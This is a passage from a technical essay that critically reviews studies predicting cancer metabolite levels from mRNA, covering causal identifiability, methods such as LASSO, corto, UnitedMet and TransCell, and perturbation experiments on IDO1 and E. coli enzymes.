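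Information moves only forward through the layers while a model processes a token, so this isn't feedback in Kennaway's sense, although there is a loop over longer stretches because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. But the consequence for researchers is similar. Removing a head can make it seem unimportant when it normally contributes a lot. If later layers also offset ordinary fluctuations in a head's output, its activations could have almost no correlation with the final logit despite feeding directly into it. Both papers examined deliberate damage, so it's unclear how often later layers offset these fluctuations in undamaged models.

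### What paired data can identify

Pearl and Bareinboim define a question as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same answer. In the Gaussian example, the average $Z$ among new samples from this population with $X = 2$ is 1 under all three structures, so it can be determined from paired observational data. The effect of raising $X$ by 2 can't be determined from those data, because the intervention raises average $Z$ by 1 under one structure and leaves it unchanged under the other two.

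The shape of the data sometimes shows which variable is the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that if the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, then, with some exceptions, a model of this form can fit the data in only one direction. The main exception is a straight-line relation with Gaussian noise, which is why this method cannot solve the example above. The method also assumes that nothing else causes both variables, which is risky to assume for tumour samples because their mixtures of cells vary.

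Otherwise, the analyst needs other kinds of data. With measurements of a suspected common cause, such as the cell shares, the analyst can check whether the link persists among samples where that cause is the same. Paired samples from several environments allow the invariance test. The most direct option is to intervene, for example by reducing the amount of an enzyme or overwriting a model's activations. If changing $X$ changes $Z$, then $X$ affects $Z$, and the same test works in the other direction. If neither change has any effect, a common cause is likely, unless a regulator masks the response.

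The results of interventions also have a limited range. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an experiment on a model's activations supports a claim about how the edit affects some measure of behaviour, such as the average change in token probabilities, over a particular set of prompts. Extending that claim to other prompts is another transportability problem. Pearl and Bareinboim's smallest example of an effect that cannot be transported has two measured variables, $X$ and $Z$. $X$ affects $Z$, an unmeasured cause affects both, and the mechanism producing $Z$ differs in the new population. A perfect experiment in the old population and unlimited observations of both variables in the new one would not determine the effect of $X$ there, so someone would have to repeat the experiment in the new population.

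## Predicting metabolites from mRNA in samples where both were measured

Many tests of whether mRNA can predict metabolites use cell lines from the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, a public collection that includes mRNA data. Cancer cell lines are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. *The landscape of cancer cell line metabolism* measured 225 metabolites in 928 of the collection's lines, from more than 20 types of cancer. Metabolites should be easier to predict in cell lines than in tumours, because a dish contains one kind of cell, without a tumour's immune cells and blood vessels, and scientists choose the nutrients.

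Three groups nevertheless got very different results from these data. One concluded that mRNA predicts few metabolites, another found an average correlation of 0.42 between predicted and measured levels, and the third reported 0.75.

### The one gene that worked

Li, Barbour and colleagues (2022), in *Gene expression is a poor predictor of steady-state metabolite abundance in cancer*, used 454 of the lines, all from solid cancers. For each metabolite they fitted a LASSO regression, which predicts the level as a weighted sum of mRNA levels. With $X_{ig}$ for the mRNA level of gene $g$ in line $i$, LASSO chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

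$$\sum_i \Big(Z_i - \beta_0 - \sum_g \beta_g X_{ig}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_g |\beta_g|.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the weights, which is necessary because there are about 20,000 genes and only 454 lines. Without the penalty, a weighted sum could match the training lines perfectly and still be useless for new ones. If no gene reduces the error enough to offset the penalty, LASSO sets every weight to zero and predicts the average for every line, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0. Xie and colleagues reported a median $R^2$ of 0 for LASSO.

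Few metabolites became predictable even when Li and colleagues accounted for each cell line's tissue of origin and growth conditions. Adding the levels of the metabolites just before and after the target in its pathway helped in some cases, so those cells evidently contained information about the target that the regression could not get from mRNA.

Li and colleagues found a single robust relationship, between the gene NNMT and the metabolite 1-methylnicotinamide. NNMT codes for an enzyme that makes this metabolite by transferring a methyl group from a donor molecule to nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3. The relationship is close to the simplest case of the formula $Z = a/k$, in which a metabolite is made at rate $a$ and removed at a rate proportional to $k$. One enzyme makes the product, and the product is stable, so differences between cells come mostly from $a$. Across 898 cell lines,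 the correlation between the mRNA and the metabolite is 0.788, so the mRNA accounts for about 62 per cent of the metabolite's variance.

Some of the rest may come from competition for methyl groups. *Histone methyltransferase activity affects metabolism in human cells independently of transcriptional regulation* examines 38 enzymes that use the same methyl donor as NNMT to attach methyl groups to histones, the proteins DNA is wound around. Across 911 cell lines, those with more total mRNA for these enzymes tended to have less 1-methylnicotinamide (correlation −0.274).

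In tumours, Li and colleagues could confirm the NNMT relationship only in samples that consisted mostly of cancer cells. They attribute this to immune cells, which don't express NNMT. Dilution by immune cells isn't enough to explain it, because if those cells contained neither the mRNA nor the metabolite, a sample with more of them would have proportionally less of both, and the two would still correlate. The correlation would break down if immune cells contained some of the metabolite without the mRNA, perhaps because they absorb it from their surroundings.

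In an example with invented numbers, the metabolite level in cancer cells equals their NNMT mRNA level, while immune cells contain 6 units of the metabolite but no NNMT mRNA.

| Sample | Share of cancer cells | mRNA level in cancer cells | mRNA in sample | Metabolite in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour A | 90% | 4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Tumour B | 90% | 10 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Tumour B, with more immune cells | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | 7.2 |

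When both samples are 90 per cent cancer cells, tumour B has more NNMT mRNA and more of the metabolite than tumour A. When tumour B's sample is only 30 per cent cancer cells, it still has more of the metabolite but less NNMT mRNA.

Other cells can cause the opposite problem. *Stromal NNMT overexpression as an independent prognostic biomarker in lung adenocarcinoma* finds high NNMT mRNA in normal blood vessels and fat, so some of a tumour sample's NNMT mRNA may not come from cancer cells. NNMT mRNA is also only loosely related to the amount of enzyme, with a Spearman correlation of 0.30 between mRNA and protein in the kidney cancers examined in *Nicotinamide‐N‐methyltransferase is a promising metabolic drug target*. So even the most reliable pair in cell lines needs checking before anyone uses it on tissue.

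### Predicting from a network of correlations

*Prediction of Metabolic Profiles from Transcriptomics Data in Human Cancer Cell Lines* (Cavicchioli and colleagues) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from 898 of the same cell lines. It uses a program called corto, which calculates the Pearson correlation between every metabolite and every gene's mRNA and keeps the links with a p-value below 0.001. If one gene and two metabolites are all correlated with one another, corto drops the weakest of the three links, assuming it is indirect. It then repeats the process on 100 random resamplings of the data to see how reliably each link appears.

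To predict a metabolite in a new sample, corto checks whether genes positively linked to it are unusually active and genes negatively linked to it are unusually inactive. The result is a score relative to the other samples in the dataset, not a concentration.

Cavicchioli and colleagues built the network from a random half of the lines and predicted metabolites in the other half, repeating this 2,000 times. The correlation between predicted and measured levels averaged 0.424. When they shuffled the gene labels in the network, the correlation fell to 0.00, so the result depends on which genes correlate with which metabolites.

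The 0.424 is an average over the 157 metabolites that had enough correlated genes to make a prediction. If we count the other 68 as 0, the average drops to about 0.30. Using many genes didn't always help. The network's predictions of 1-methylnicotinamide had an average correlation of 0.73 with the measured levels, slightly lower than the 0.788 for NNMT mRNA alone.

Some of the other strongly correlated pairs also make biochemical sense. The gene DPYD codes for an enzyme that breaks down uracil, one of the building blocks of RNA, and its mRNA has a correlation of 0.692 with a later product of that pathway. SLC6A8 codes for a protein that carries creatine into the cell, and its mRNA has a correlation of 0.627 with creatine. The enzyme IDO1 starts the conversion of tryptophan into kynurenine, a metabolite that suppresses immune cells, but the correlation between IDO1 mRNA and kynurenine is only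 0.376. Because there are 898 cell lines, this correlation still has a p-value of about $10^{-31}$, although it accounts for only 14 per cent of the variance.

A harder test is to build the network on one dataset and predict metabolites in another. The second dataset was the NCI-60, an older collection in which 57 cell lines had both kinds of measurement. The network built on the NCI-60 could make predictions for 34 metabolites in the Encyclopedia, and for 22 of them the predictions had a significant positive correlation with the measured levels. The network built on the Encyclopedia achieved this for 11 of 21 metabolites in the NCI-60. The two collections share some widely used cell lines, so this tests whether predictions hold in another laboratory's data more than whether they hold in new cells.

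Methionine, tyrosine, leucine, phenylalanine and uracil all had correlations above 0.4 in both directions. Human cells can't make methionine, leucine or phenylalanine, so these correlations can't come from mRNA for enzymes that produce them. The mRNA may instead reflect how fast the cells import amino acids or use them to build proteins. The growth medium might also affect both mRNA and metabolites, and then the prediction could fail in cells grown in a different medium.

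Allantoin had a significant negative correlation in both directions, so lines with high predicted levels tended to have low measured ones. Both results reflect the same disagreement between the datasets. If a gene rises with allantoin in one dataset and falls with it in the other, a network built from either dataset will get the other backwards. This is possibly because humans lack a working copy of the enzyme that produces allantoin in most mammals. Much of the allantoin in a dish of human cells could therefore come from the animal serum in the growth medium, and its relation to mRNA might depend on how each laboratory fed its cells. Someone who had only mRNA from the second dataset could not have noticed the reversal.

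The paper also applies the Encyclopedia network to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, from old and young people. Across metabolites, the predicted differences between the age groups had a correlation of 0.4 with the measured differences. This shows some ability to predict which metabolites change with age, but not that the network can predict which person has more of a given metabolite.

### How UnitedMet works

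Li and colleagues fitted a separate model for each metabolite. UnitedMet, by Xie and colleagues, fits one model to all genes and metabolites together and can combine datasets from laboratories whose measurements are on different scales.

The first step is to rank the samples within each dataset, separately for each gene and each metabolite. Samples in which the instrument did not detect a metabolite tie for last place in that metabolite's ranking.

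Next, UnitedMet assumes that each tumour $i$ has a hidden score for each feature $j$, where a feature is either a gene or a metabolite. A tumour with a higher score tends to rank higher, but not always. The Plackett–Luce model turns the scores into probabilities by treating a ranking as a series of choices. It picks the top tumour first, then the next from those that remain, and so on. With $\theta_{ij}$ for the score, the probability of the order 1, 2, …, $n$ for feature $j$ is

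$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{ij}}}{e^{\theta_{ij}} + e^{\theta_{i+1,j}} + \dots + e^{\theta_{nj}}}.$$

Suppose three tumours have $e^\theta$ equal to 4, 2 and 1. The probability that they rank in that order is $\frac47 \times \frac23 \approx 0.38$, and the probability of the reverse order is $\frac17 \times \frac26 \approx 0.05$. When samples tie for last place, the model leaves out the choices among them because their order is unknown.

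The scores aren't free to take any values. UnitedMet builds them from a limited number of shared factors:

$$\theta_{ij} = \sum_k W_{ik} H_{kj}.$$

$W_{ik}$ is how strongly tumour $i$ shows factor $k$, and $H_{kj}$ is how strongly feature $j$ responds to it. The factors have no labels, but one might correspond roughly to low oxygen. Many genes and several metabolites would then have large values of $H$ for that factor.

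The factors link mRNA to metabolites. The reference datasets, which include both layers, determine how genes and metabolites respond to each factor. In a new tumour, the mRNA ranks indicate which factors are strong, and the method uses those factors to predict metabolite scores. Xie and colleagues chose the number of factors by hiding some known metabolites and checking how well the method recovered them with different numbers.

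UnitedMet is also Bayesian, so it approximates a distribution of plausible values for $W$ and $H$. It draws 1,000 sets of values from this approximation and generates a ranking from each. The average rank is the prediction, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. Metabolites with higher uncertainty tended to have less accurate predictions, so a user can discard the least certain ones.

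UnitedMet's uncertainty estimate assumes that the metabolites respond to the factors in the same way in the new tumours. If the relation between mRNA and metabolites has changed, the predictions can be wrong even when their estimated uncertainty is low. Ranks also hide differences in average metabolite level between cohorts, so errors in predicting those differences can't lower the reported accuracy.

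### How accurate it is

Xie and colleagues used four cohorts of patients with the most common kidney cancer, containing 50, 71, 76 and 144 samples. They predicted the metabolites in each cohort using data from the other three, and called a metabolite "well predicted" if the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured ranks was positive and statistically significant. Between 48 and 67 per cent of metabolites were well predicted, depending on the cohort, excluding any that no other cohort had measured.

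UnitedMet did better in all four cohorts than both LASSO and MIRTH, an earlier method by Freeman and colleagues. The comparison with LASSO may be a little unfair, because LASSO was trained on unranked metabolite levels pooled across laboratories. Like UnitedMet, MIRTH uses ranks, so ranking can't explain UnitedMet's advantage over it.

UnitedMet tended to predict the same metabolites well in different cohorts. Its accuracy across metabolites was correlated between every pair of cohorts, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.83. Fifty-nine metabolites passed in at least three cohorts, including kynurenine and N-acetylneuraminate (a sugar found on cell surfaces), which both had an average correlation of 0.64. Amino acids and carbohydrates were overrepresented among the 59, and lipids were underrepresented.

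Xie and colleagues also trained on two breast cancer cohorts totalling 126 samples and predicted metabolites in 258 triple-negative tumours, which lack the three receptors that the main targeted drugs for breast cancer act on. In these tumours, 42 per cent of metabolites passed. They describe this as evidence that UnitedMet generalises across cancer types, but all three cohorts were breast cancer, so it is evidence only about generalising to a new cohort and subtype.

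A metabolite can count as "well predicted" even when the correlation is weak. Testing hundreds of metabolites will produce some significant correlations by chance, so Xie and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among those that pass, to 10 per cent. The usual procedure sets the p-value limit at 0.1 times the share of metabolites that pass. If half pass, the limit is 0.05, and a correlation of about $2/\sqrt{n}$ is enough in a cohort of $n$ samples. That is 0.28 for the smallest kidney cohort and about 0.13 for the breast cohort.

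One way to interpret such numbers is to ask how often the predictor would put two random samples in the right order. A coin would be right half the time. For bell-curve data with Pearson correlation $r$, the chance is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The table below applies this to the weakest correlation that could pass each test. The thresholds are approximate, and most of the metabolites that passed will have had stronger correlations.

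| Test | Samples | Metabolites that passed | Weakest passing correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corto, NCI-60 to Encyclopedia | about 900 | 22 of 34 | 0.07 | 52% |
| corto, Encyclopedia to NCI-60 | 57 | 11 of 21 | 0.26 | 58% |
| UnitedMet, breast cancer | 258 | 42% | 0.13 | 54% |
| UnitedMet, kidney cancer | 50 to 144 | 48% to 67% | 0.15 to 0.28 | 55% to 59% |

Weaker correlations pass in larger tests, so the percentages can't be compared directly. UnitedMet had its lowest share in the breast cohort, even though the threshold there was the easiest to pass. Kynurenine's correlation of 0.64 in the kidney cohorts corresponds to ranking about 73 per cent of sample pairs in the right order. That could be useful for comparing groups of patients, but it is a weak basis for decisions about one person.

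In a 2024 preprint, Xie and colleagues report the same 48 to 67 per cent but give the limit on the false discovery rate as 5 per cent. The two limits are unlikely to produce the same percentages, so one of them is probably misreported. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, because the stricter limit would only raise the weakest passing correlation in the breast cohort from about 0.13 to 0.14.

A more serious concern is that three of the four kidney cohorts include normal kidney tissue from next to the tumour. Tumours and normal tissue differ in many genes and many metabolites, so a predictor could do well just by telling them apart. Suppose a metabolite is higher in every tumour than in every normal sample, and the predictor knows only which samples are tumours and orders them randomly otherwise. If a share $p$ of the samples are tumours, the expected Spearman correlation is

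$$\rho = 3p(1-p).$$

With equal numbers of each, that is 0.75, even though the predictor uses no information about how one tumour differs from another. Real metabolites rarely separate so cleanly, and the cohort of 50 contained only tumours, so this can't explain all of UnitedMet's success. Calculating the correlations within tumours alone would show how much it explains.

### Predicting where carbon atoms go

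Isotope tracing, which tracks heavy carbon atoms from a nutrient, gives some information about flux. Versions of a molecule with different numbers of heavy atoms are called isotopologs. For example, citrate M+2 is the isotopolog of citrate in which two of the six carbon atoms are heavy. It mostly forms when heavy carbon from glucose enters the citric acid cycle, a central set of energy-producing reactions.

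For their tests on random halves of each dataset, Xie and colleagues kept only isotopologs that made up at least 10 per cent of their metabolite on average, because small fluctuations in the rare ones are hard to interpret. This left few to predict:

| Dataset | Samples | Isotopologs tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue, heavy glucose | 76 | 23 | 52% |
| Lung cancer cell lines, heavy glucose | 85 | 9 | 56% |
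| Lung cancer cell lines, heavy glutamine | 85 | 8 | 63% |
| Lung tumours, heavy glucose | 42 | 29 | 24% |

In the first three datasets together, 22 of 40 isotopologs passed. The lung tumour dataset did much worse, but it had only about 21 samples in each half, which left little data for training and meant that a correlation in the test half had to be around 0.5 to pass.

Measured citrate M+2 had a correlation of 0.39 with UnitedMet's predicted rank in kidney tissue and 0.44 in the lung cell lines. Xie and colleagues compared this with a simpler approach, adding up the activity of the genes known to be involved in a pathway. A score for the genes involved in using oxygen to produce energy had correlations of 0.22 and 0.16 with citrate M+2, and neither was significant. With about 40 test samples, the difference between 0.39 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The result for lactate M+3,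 which reflects the breakdown of glucose into lactate, is more convincing, because UnitedMet's correlation was 0.43 and the pathway score's was 0.05.

So the activity of a pathway's own genes may be a poor predictor of the flow through it, even when mRNA as a whole contains some information about that flow. This agrees with Hoppe's finding that combinations of genes are more informative than single enzymes. But this test used random halves of one dataset, the easiest kind of test, and none of the four results involves a new laboratory.

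### Which metabolites are predictable

*Metab8D* (2026) tests how well eight kinds of data, including mutations, chemical marks on DNA, proteins and several types of RNA, predict metabolites in about 1,000 cancer cell lines. RNA was among the best predictors. Levels of the corresponding enzymes could predict metabolites at the edges of the metabolic network. Predicting metabolites in the centre required combinations of genes and proteins involved in signalling and the control of oxidation, and the levels of these central metabolites did not necessarily reflect the activity of their own pathways.

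We would expect this from how metabolites are produced and consumed. A metabolite at the edge of the metabolic network, such as 1-methylnicotinamide, may have one enzyme making it and little that removes it. Many reactions produce and consume a central metabolite such as pyruvate, so its level depends on the balance between them, which may depend on signals that affect many enzymes at once.

A combined predictor can still work for central metabolites, but it is probably more fragile than one that predicts a metabolite from its only producing enzyme, because more of the steps in between can change. For example, a predictor that has learned that a certain signalling state goes with high pyruvate relies on every step between them staying the same.

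In *MetaSage*, a machine-learning study of 15 cohorts from 11 cancer types, the metabolites whose predicted and measured levels correlated significantly varied widely from cohort to cohort. The study attributes part of this variation to batch effects, which are differences in how laboratories processed their samples. Another part may arise because smaller cohorts need stronger correlations to reach significance. UnitedMet's results were more consistent, but all four of its main cohorts had the same type of kidney cancer.

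### Why one study reports 0.75

Yeh, Paithankar and colleagues (2024), in *TransCell*, report by far the best results on the Encyclopedia's cell lines. They used a neural network and first trained part of it, an autoencoder, on mRNA from 9,185 tumours. The autoencoder learns to compress the mRNA levels of 5,000 genes into 200 numbers from which it can reconstruct the originals. They trained it further on mRNA from the cell lines, then added layers that predict a metabolite from the 200 numbers, with a separate model for each metabolite.

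They report an average Spearman correlation of 0.744 for 20 randomly chosen metabolites, after dividing 915 lines randomly into fifths and testing on each fifth in turn. This is very hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion that few metabolites are predictable.

The choice of metabolites isn't the reason, because the 20 were picked at random and the average was 0.746 when Yeh and colleagues predicted all 225.

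Some of the gap comes from using different measures. For a predictor whose values are on the right scale, $R^2$ is the square of the Pearson correlation, so corto's average of 0.424 would correspond to an $R^2$ of only about 0.18. LASSO can also give an $R^2$ of exactly 0 when the relationship is weak, because it can set all its weights to zero. But for normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.744 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.58, so the difference in measures can't fully explain a typical $R^2$ of 0.

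The choice of cell lines probably explains some of the difference too. Li and colleagues used only solid cancers and tried adjusting for tissue and growth conditions. The larger set includes blood cancers, which differ from solid cancers in both mRNA and metabolism. If a fraction $p$ of the lines were blood cancers and some metabolite separated them perfectly from the rest, a predictor that could only tell the two groups apart would reach a correlation of $3p(1-p)$, which is 0.48 when $p$ is 0.2. Random splits leave every cancer type in both the training and test sets, so a predictor can score well this way.

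However, corto also used random splits of nearly the same lines, including blood cancers, and averaged 0.424 after leaving out the metabolites with no correlated genes. A better model and more training data could explain part of the remaining difference. Corto is a fairly crude predictor, as its result for 1-methylnicotinamide suggests, and it trained on half the lines rather than about 70 per cent.

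What I find hardest to explain by a better model is how uniform the results are.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average over all 225 metabolites is 0.740 to 0.753. An interval that narrow implies a standard deviation of only about 0.05 between metabolites, so nearly all must have scored between 0.65 and 0.85. Every other study here found large differences between metabolites, and there are good biochemical reasons to expect them.

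Other results from the same study are also surprisingly good. For 2,000 randomly chosen genes, a simpler model predicted from mRNA whether each gene was mutated, with an average AUROC of 0.990. Most mutations in cancer cells have little effect on anything, so it is hard to see how mRNA could reveal nearly all of them.

A possible explanation is that lines used in training somehow contributed to the scores. The main text of the paper describes separate test sets, but it doesn't specify exactly which lines went into the Spearman correlations. If they included training lines, high and uniform values would be unsurprising, because a large network can partly memorise its training data. This is only a guess, but there is a simple way to check the result. For a well-calibrated predictor, the typical error (the root mean squared error, or RMSE) depends on the metabolite's standard deviation $\sigma$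 and the Pearson correlation $r$:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

Yeh and colleagues report an average RMSE of 0.237. This would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75 if the metabolites' typical standard deviation is about 0.36, but only about 0.3 if it is nearer 0.25. Anyone can calculate the standard deviations from the public metabolite data.

The same formula explains why Yeh and colleagues list methylnicotinamide as poorly predicted, even though the other two groups predicted it better than any other metabolite. Yeh and colleagues ranked metabolites by RMSE without adjusting for how much each one varies. Suppose one metabolite has a standard deviation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.79 with its predictions, which gives an RMSE of 0.37. Another has a standard deviation of 0.2, and its predictor just guesses the average. Its RMSE is 0.20, so it ranks as better predicted. This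 may also be why their five best-predicted metabolites are all lipids, which UnitedMet predicted relatively badly.

Yeh and colleagues didn't test their metabolite predictions on outside data, but they did test a separate model that predicts proteins. Its average correlation fell from 0.792 within the original data to 0.360 in another dataset. Some of that drop comes from differences between the datasets' measurements. For the oestrogen receptor, the two sets of measurements had a correlation of only 0.035, so no predictor could do well on both. Still, a similar drop for metabolites would bring the correlation of 0.746 down to about the level of the other studies. Until someone repeats the analysis, corto's 0.3 to 0.4 seems a more reasonable estimate of how well mRNA predicts an average metabolite in held-out cell lines.

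### Scoring only the best-predicted features

A study of gut microbes shows how much an average can depend on what it includes. Cosma, Pillay and colleagues (2026), in *Predicted meta-omics*, compared five models for predicting one kind of measurement on these microbes from another, including metabolites from genes, mRNA or proteins. The data came from 132 people with and without inflammatory bowel disease, most of whom gave more than one sample. The researchers split the data into training and test sets ten times, always keeping each person's samples together so that a model couldn't score well by matching test samples to training samples from the same person.

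They report correlations of up to 0.77 for mRNA and 0.74 for metabolites. The simpler models, such as elastic net (a relative of LASSO), did best, which is another reason to doubt that a neural network alone explains TransCell's results. But they compared the models by averaging over only the 50 best-predicted features, as is conventional in this field, and they picked those 50 by their performance on the test data.

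This can raise the score a great deal. If a method predicted 500 metabolites with correlations that followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the best 50 would average about 0.65. Even if none of the metabolites were predictable, the best 50 would average about 0.2 by chance in a single test with 80 independent samples. Averaging each metabolite's correlation over ten splits, as Cosma and colleagues did, reduces the effect of chance but not the increase from selecting the metabolites that are easiest to predict.

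The convention is reasonable for testing whether some metabolites are predictable, or for comparing models. It is little help in judging how well a model predicts a metabolite chosen in advance for medical reasons. It would be fairer to pick the best 50 on one set of patients and report the prediction accuracy for those 50 on another.

Cosma and colleagues also used the predicted features to classify who had inflammatory bowel disease, and did about as well as with measured ones. This doesn't show that the predicted metabolite levels were accurate. A model calculates them entirely from the other measurements, so they contain no information about the disease that those measurements lack. A classifier could use them successfully even if they were inaccurate, as long as they preserved the differences between sick and healthy people in those measurements.

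## What happens to the link when cells are perturbed

In the tests on cell lines and tumours, nobody had deleted a gene or blocked an enzyme, so the results don't show whether the predictions would hold after such a change. Experiments that do change the cells give mixed results. When researchers removed one enzyme from cancer cells, its metabolites changed as correlations in tumours had suggested. But bacteria that lost an enzyme often kept most of their metabolites steady, and the amount of an enzyme was a poor predictor of how fast its reaction ran.

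### Which pairs correlate in tumours

Of the 988 samples in *A multimodal atlas of tumour metabolism reveals the architecture of gene–metabolite covariation*, 764 are tumours and 224 are adjacent normal tissue. To find correlations that hold across cancer types, the researchers used only the tumours. They kept the 16,082 genes that all 15 datasets cover and the 276 metabolites that at least eight cover, which gives about 4.4 million gene–metabolite pairs. For each pair, they compared tumours two at a time within the same dataset and counted how often the tumour with more of the mRNA also had more of the metabolite.

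Only 0.51 per cent of the metabolite-gene pairs correlated significantly, but 97 per cent of the metabolites correlated with at least one gene. The individual correlations are not very stable. Estimates from two non-overlapping parts of the data had a Spearman correlation of 0.31, which the researchers describe as a high degree of consistency. That description seems overstated.

If enzymes directly caused most of these correlations, the genes and metabolites should usually be close together in the network of reactions. The researchers counted a pair as close if the gene's enzyme takes part in a reaction with the metabolite, or in the next reaction along. Only 2.5 per cent of the significant pairs were close. That figure is a little misleading, because most pairs have no defined distance. A distance is defined only when the network model includes both the gene and the metabolite, and many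 of the genes have nothing to do with metabolism.

| | All pairs | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,438,632 | 22,619 |
| With a defined distance | 473,206 | 3,304 |
| Close | 78,672 | 565 |
| Close, as a share of the total | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Close, as a share of those with a defined distance | 16.6% | 17.1% |

The paper reports that close pairs are overrepresented among the significant ones, with an odds ratio of 1.42, but this counts every pair without a defined distance as distant. Among pairs that have a distance, the share of close ones is almost the same whether or not they correlate (16.6 and 17.1 per cent), and the odds ratio drops to about 1.04. So genes in the metabolic network are somewhat more likely than other genes to correlate with metabolites, but the distance between a gene's enzyme and the metabolite makes hardly any difference on average.

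The strongest correlations are an exception. The strongest positive correlation is between kynurenine and IDO1, which encodes the enzyme that starts converting tryptophan into kynurenine. The two strongest negative correlations are between metabolites and the enzymes that break them down.

Many of the others seem to come from immune cells in the samples. Three metabolites account for 17 per cent of significant pairs. Two of them, quinolinate and nicotinamide mononucleotide, belong to the pathway that makes NAD⁺, a molecule that carries electrons between reactions, and they correlate with many immune signalling genes. The researchers used the mRNA of 141 genes to estimate how many immune cells each tumour contained, and these two metabolites had the strongest association with that estimate.

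Measurements on separated cells support this explanation. Ovarian tumours with more immune cells had less NAD⁺, and T cells purified from ovarian tumours contained less than half as much NAD⁺ as the tumours' non-immune cells. As with other correlations from mixed samples, changing an immune gene's activity within a cell might not change that cell's NAD⁺.

Rare cells can have a large effect on the whole sample. Mast cells, a type of immune cell, make histamine. In a typical dataset, histamine levels varied about 740-fold between tumours. Histamine rose with the mRNA of genes characteristic of mast cells, even when the researchers left out the gene for the enzyme that makes it.

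The effect of immune cells also differs between cancers. Two types of liver cancer had more immune-associated metabolites than any other cancer in the atlas, but shared only three of them. A predictor trained to estimate metabolites from immune genes in one would probably do badly in the other.

### Removing IDO1

For eight metabolites, the most strongly correlated gene was close to the metabolite in the network, and its correlation was much stronger than any other gene's. The researchers predicted that interfering with these genes would be especially likely to change the metabolites. IDO1 was the most strongly correlated gene for two of the eight, kynurenine and tryptophan.

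They tested this by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 to disable IDO1 in HCT116, a line of human colon cancer cells. Kynurenine fell and tryptophan rose, as expected if the enzyme was no longer converting tryptophan into kynurenine. The fall in kynurenine was not very surprising, since biologists already knew how cells make it. The rise in tryptophan is more informative because cells also build tryptophan into proteins and use it in other reactions, so it wasn't obvious that blocking one use would raise its level.

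The correlations also differ between two enzymes in the same pathway. IDO1's enzyme makes an intermediate, which a second enzyme, AFMID, turns into kynurenine. AFMID's mRNA did not correlate with kynurenine in the tumours or in about 900 cell lines, although the reaction network alone would suggest that AFMID is the better predictor because it makes kynurenine directly. Cells probably have more AFMID than they need, so the amount of kynurenine depends on how much of the intermediate IDO1 supplies. The researchers did not report disabling AFMID, which would have tested this explanation.

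They also reanalysed another group's data on GGT1, a gene whose mRNA correlates with oxidised glutathione. In human kidney cells with reduced GGT1, oxidised glutathione rose ($p = 0.029$). With four samples in each group, this is the smallest p-value the test can give, so every sample with reduced GGT1 had more oxidised glutathione than every control.

These results show that a correlation in tumours can correctly predict the effect of an intervention. However, the IDO1 experiment had only three cultures in each condition, and both genes came from a short list of the most promising cases, so we can infer very little about the other 22,000 or so correlations. The researchers also used interferon-γ, an immune signal, to switch on IDO1 in the colon cancer cells. Disabling the gene in cells where it was off would presumably have changed nothing.

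It is also unclear which cells produce the kynurenine in an actual tumour. Among the cell types in single-cell data, dendritic cells, another type of immune cell, have the highest IDO1 mRNA. Kynurenine correlated with a set of genes typical of active dendritic cells, even when the set excluded IDO1. The kynurenine could come from a few dendritic cells with a lot of the enzyme or from many more cells of other types with a little. If dendritic cells are the source, disabling IDO1 only in the cancer cells might barely affect the tumour's kynurenine. The atlas paper suggests that measuring metabolites in single cells would settle the question.

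### Bacteria that lose an enzyme

Scientists can perturb bacteria far more systematically than tumours. In *Multiple high-throughput analyses monitor the response of E. coli to perturbations*, Ishii, Nakahigashi and colleagues (2007) measured mRNA, proteins, metabolites and fluxes in 24 strains that each lacked one gene, and in normal bacteria at several growth rates.

Most of the deletions caused surprisingly small changes in mRNA and proteins, and metabolite levels were also mostly stable. The bacteria had rerouted material through other reactions. Because the deleted gene's mRNA was gone, a predictor that gave that gene a lot of weight would have wrongly predicted a large change in metabolites.

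When growth rate changed, the bacteria adjusted their enzyme levels, which kept metabolite levels steady. Similarly, $Z$ in the formula $Z = a/k$ stays the same when production and consumption both double. Metabolite levels were also stable in the other experiment, where enzyme levels barely changed. In neither experiment would the size of the change in mRNA have indicated the size of the change in metabolites.

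The growth conditions may have made the deletions easier to survive. The bacteria grew in a chemostat, a vessel in which the inflow of fresh medium sets the growth rate. All the deletion strains grew at 0.2 per hour, whereas the normal bacteria grew at up to 0.7. Slow growth requires less flux, which probably left more spare capacity to reroute it.

Deletion is also limited as a test in a more basic way, because the bacteria have many generations to adjust before anyone measures them, and researchers can't delete a gene that the cell needs to survive. Donati, Kuntz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-omics Analysis of CRISPRi-Knockdowns Identifies Mechanisms that Buffer Decreases of Enzymes*, avoided both problems with CRISPR interference, which uses a disabled form of Cas9 that binds to a gene and blocks its transcription without cutting the DNA. A chemical switches it on at a chosen moment.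 After that, the cell makes little or no new enzyme, and growth dilutes the enzyme it already has. If production stops completely, the amount per cell falls fivefold in a little over two doublings.

They made 7,177 strains that together targeted 1,513 of the 1,515 genes in a standard model of *E. coli* metabolism, and grew them in one culture. They then switched on the interference and sequenced samples every hour for 14 hours to see which strains were becoming rarer. About three quarters of the strains held steady or became slightly more common. For 253 genes, at least two strains lost half their relative abundance, but this took 7.8 hours on average. Only seven targets had an effect in under four hours.

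Most enzymes can fall well below their normal level before growth slows. To find out why, Donati and colleagues measured 1,506 proteins and 119 metabolites in 29 strains with a target enzyme and one control strain, 4.5 hours after switching on the interference. The target enzymes had fallen about fivefold on average. Ten of the strains were growing more slowly, but how much a strain slowed did not correlate with how much of its enzyme it had lost. In strains that grew normally, most other proteins hardly changed.

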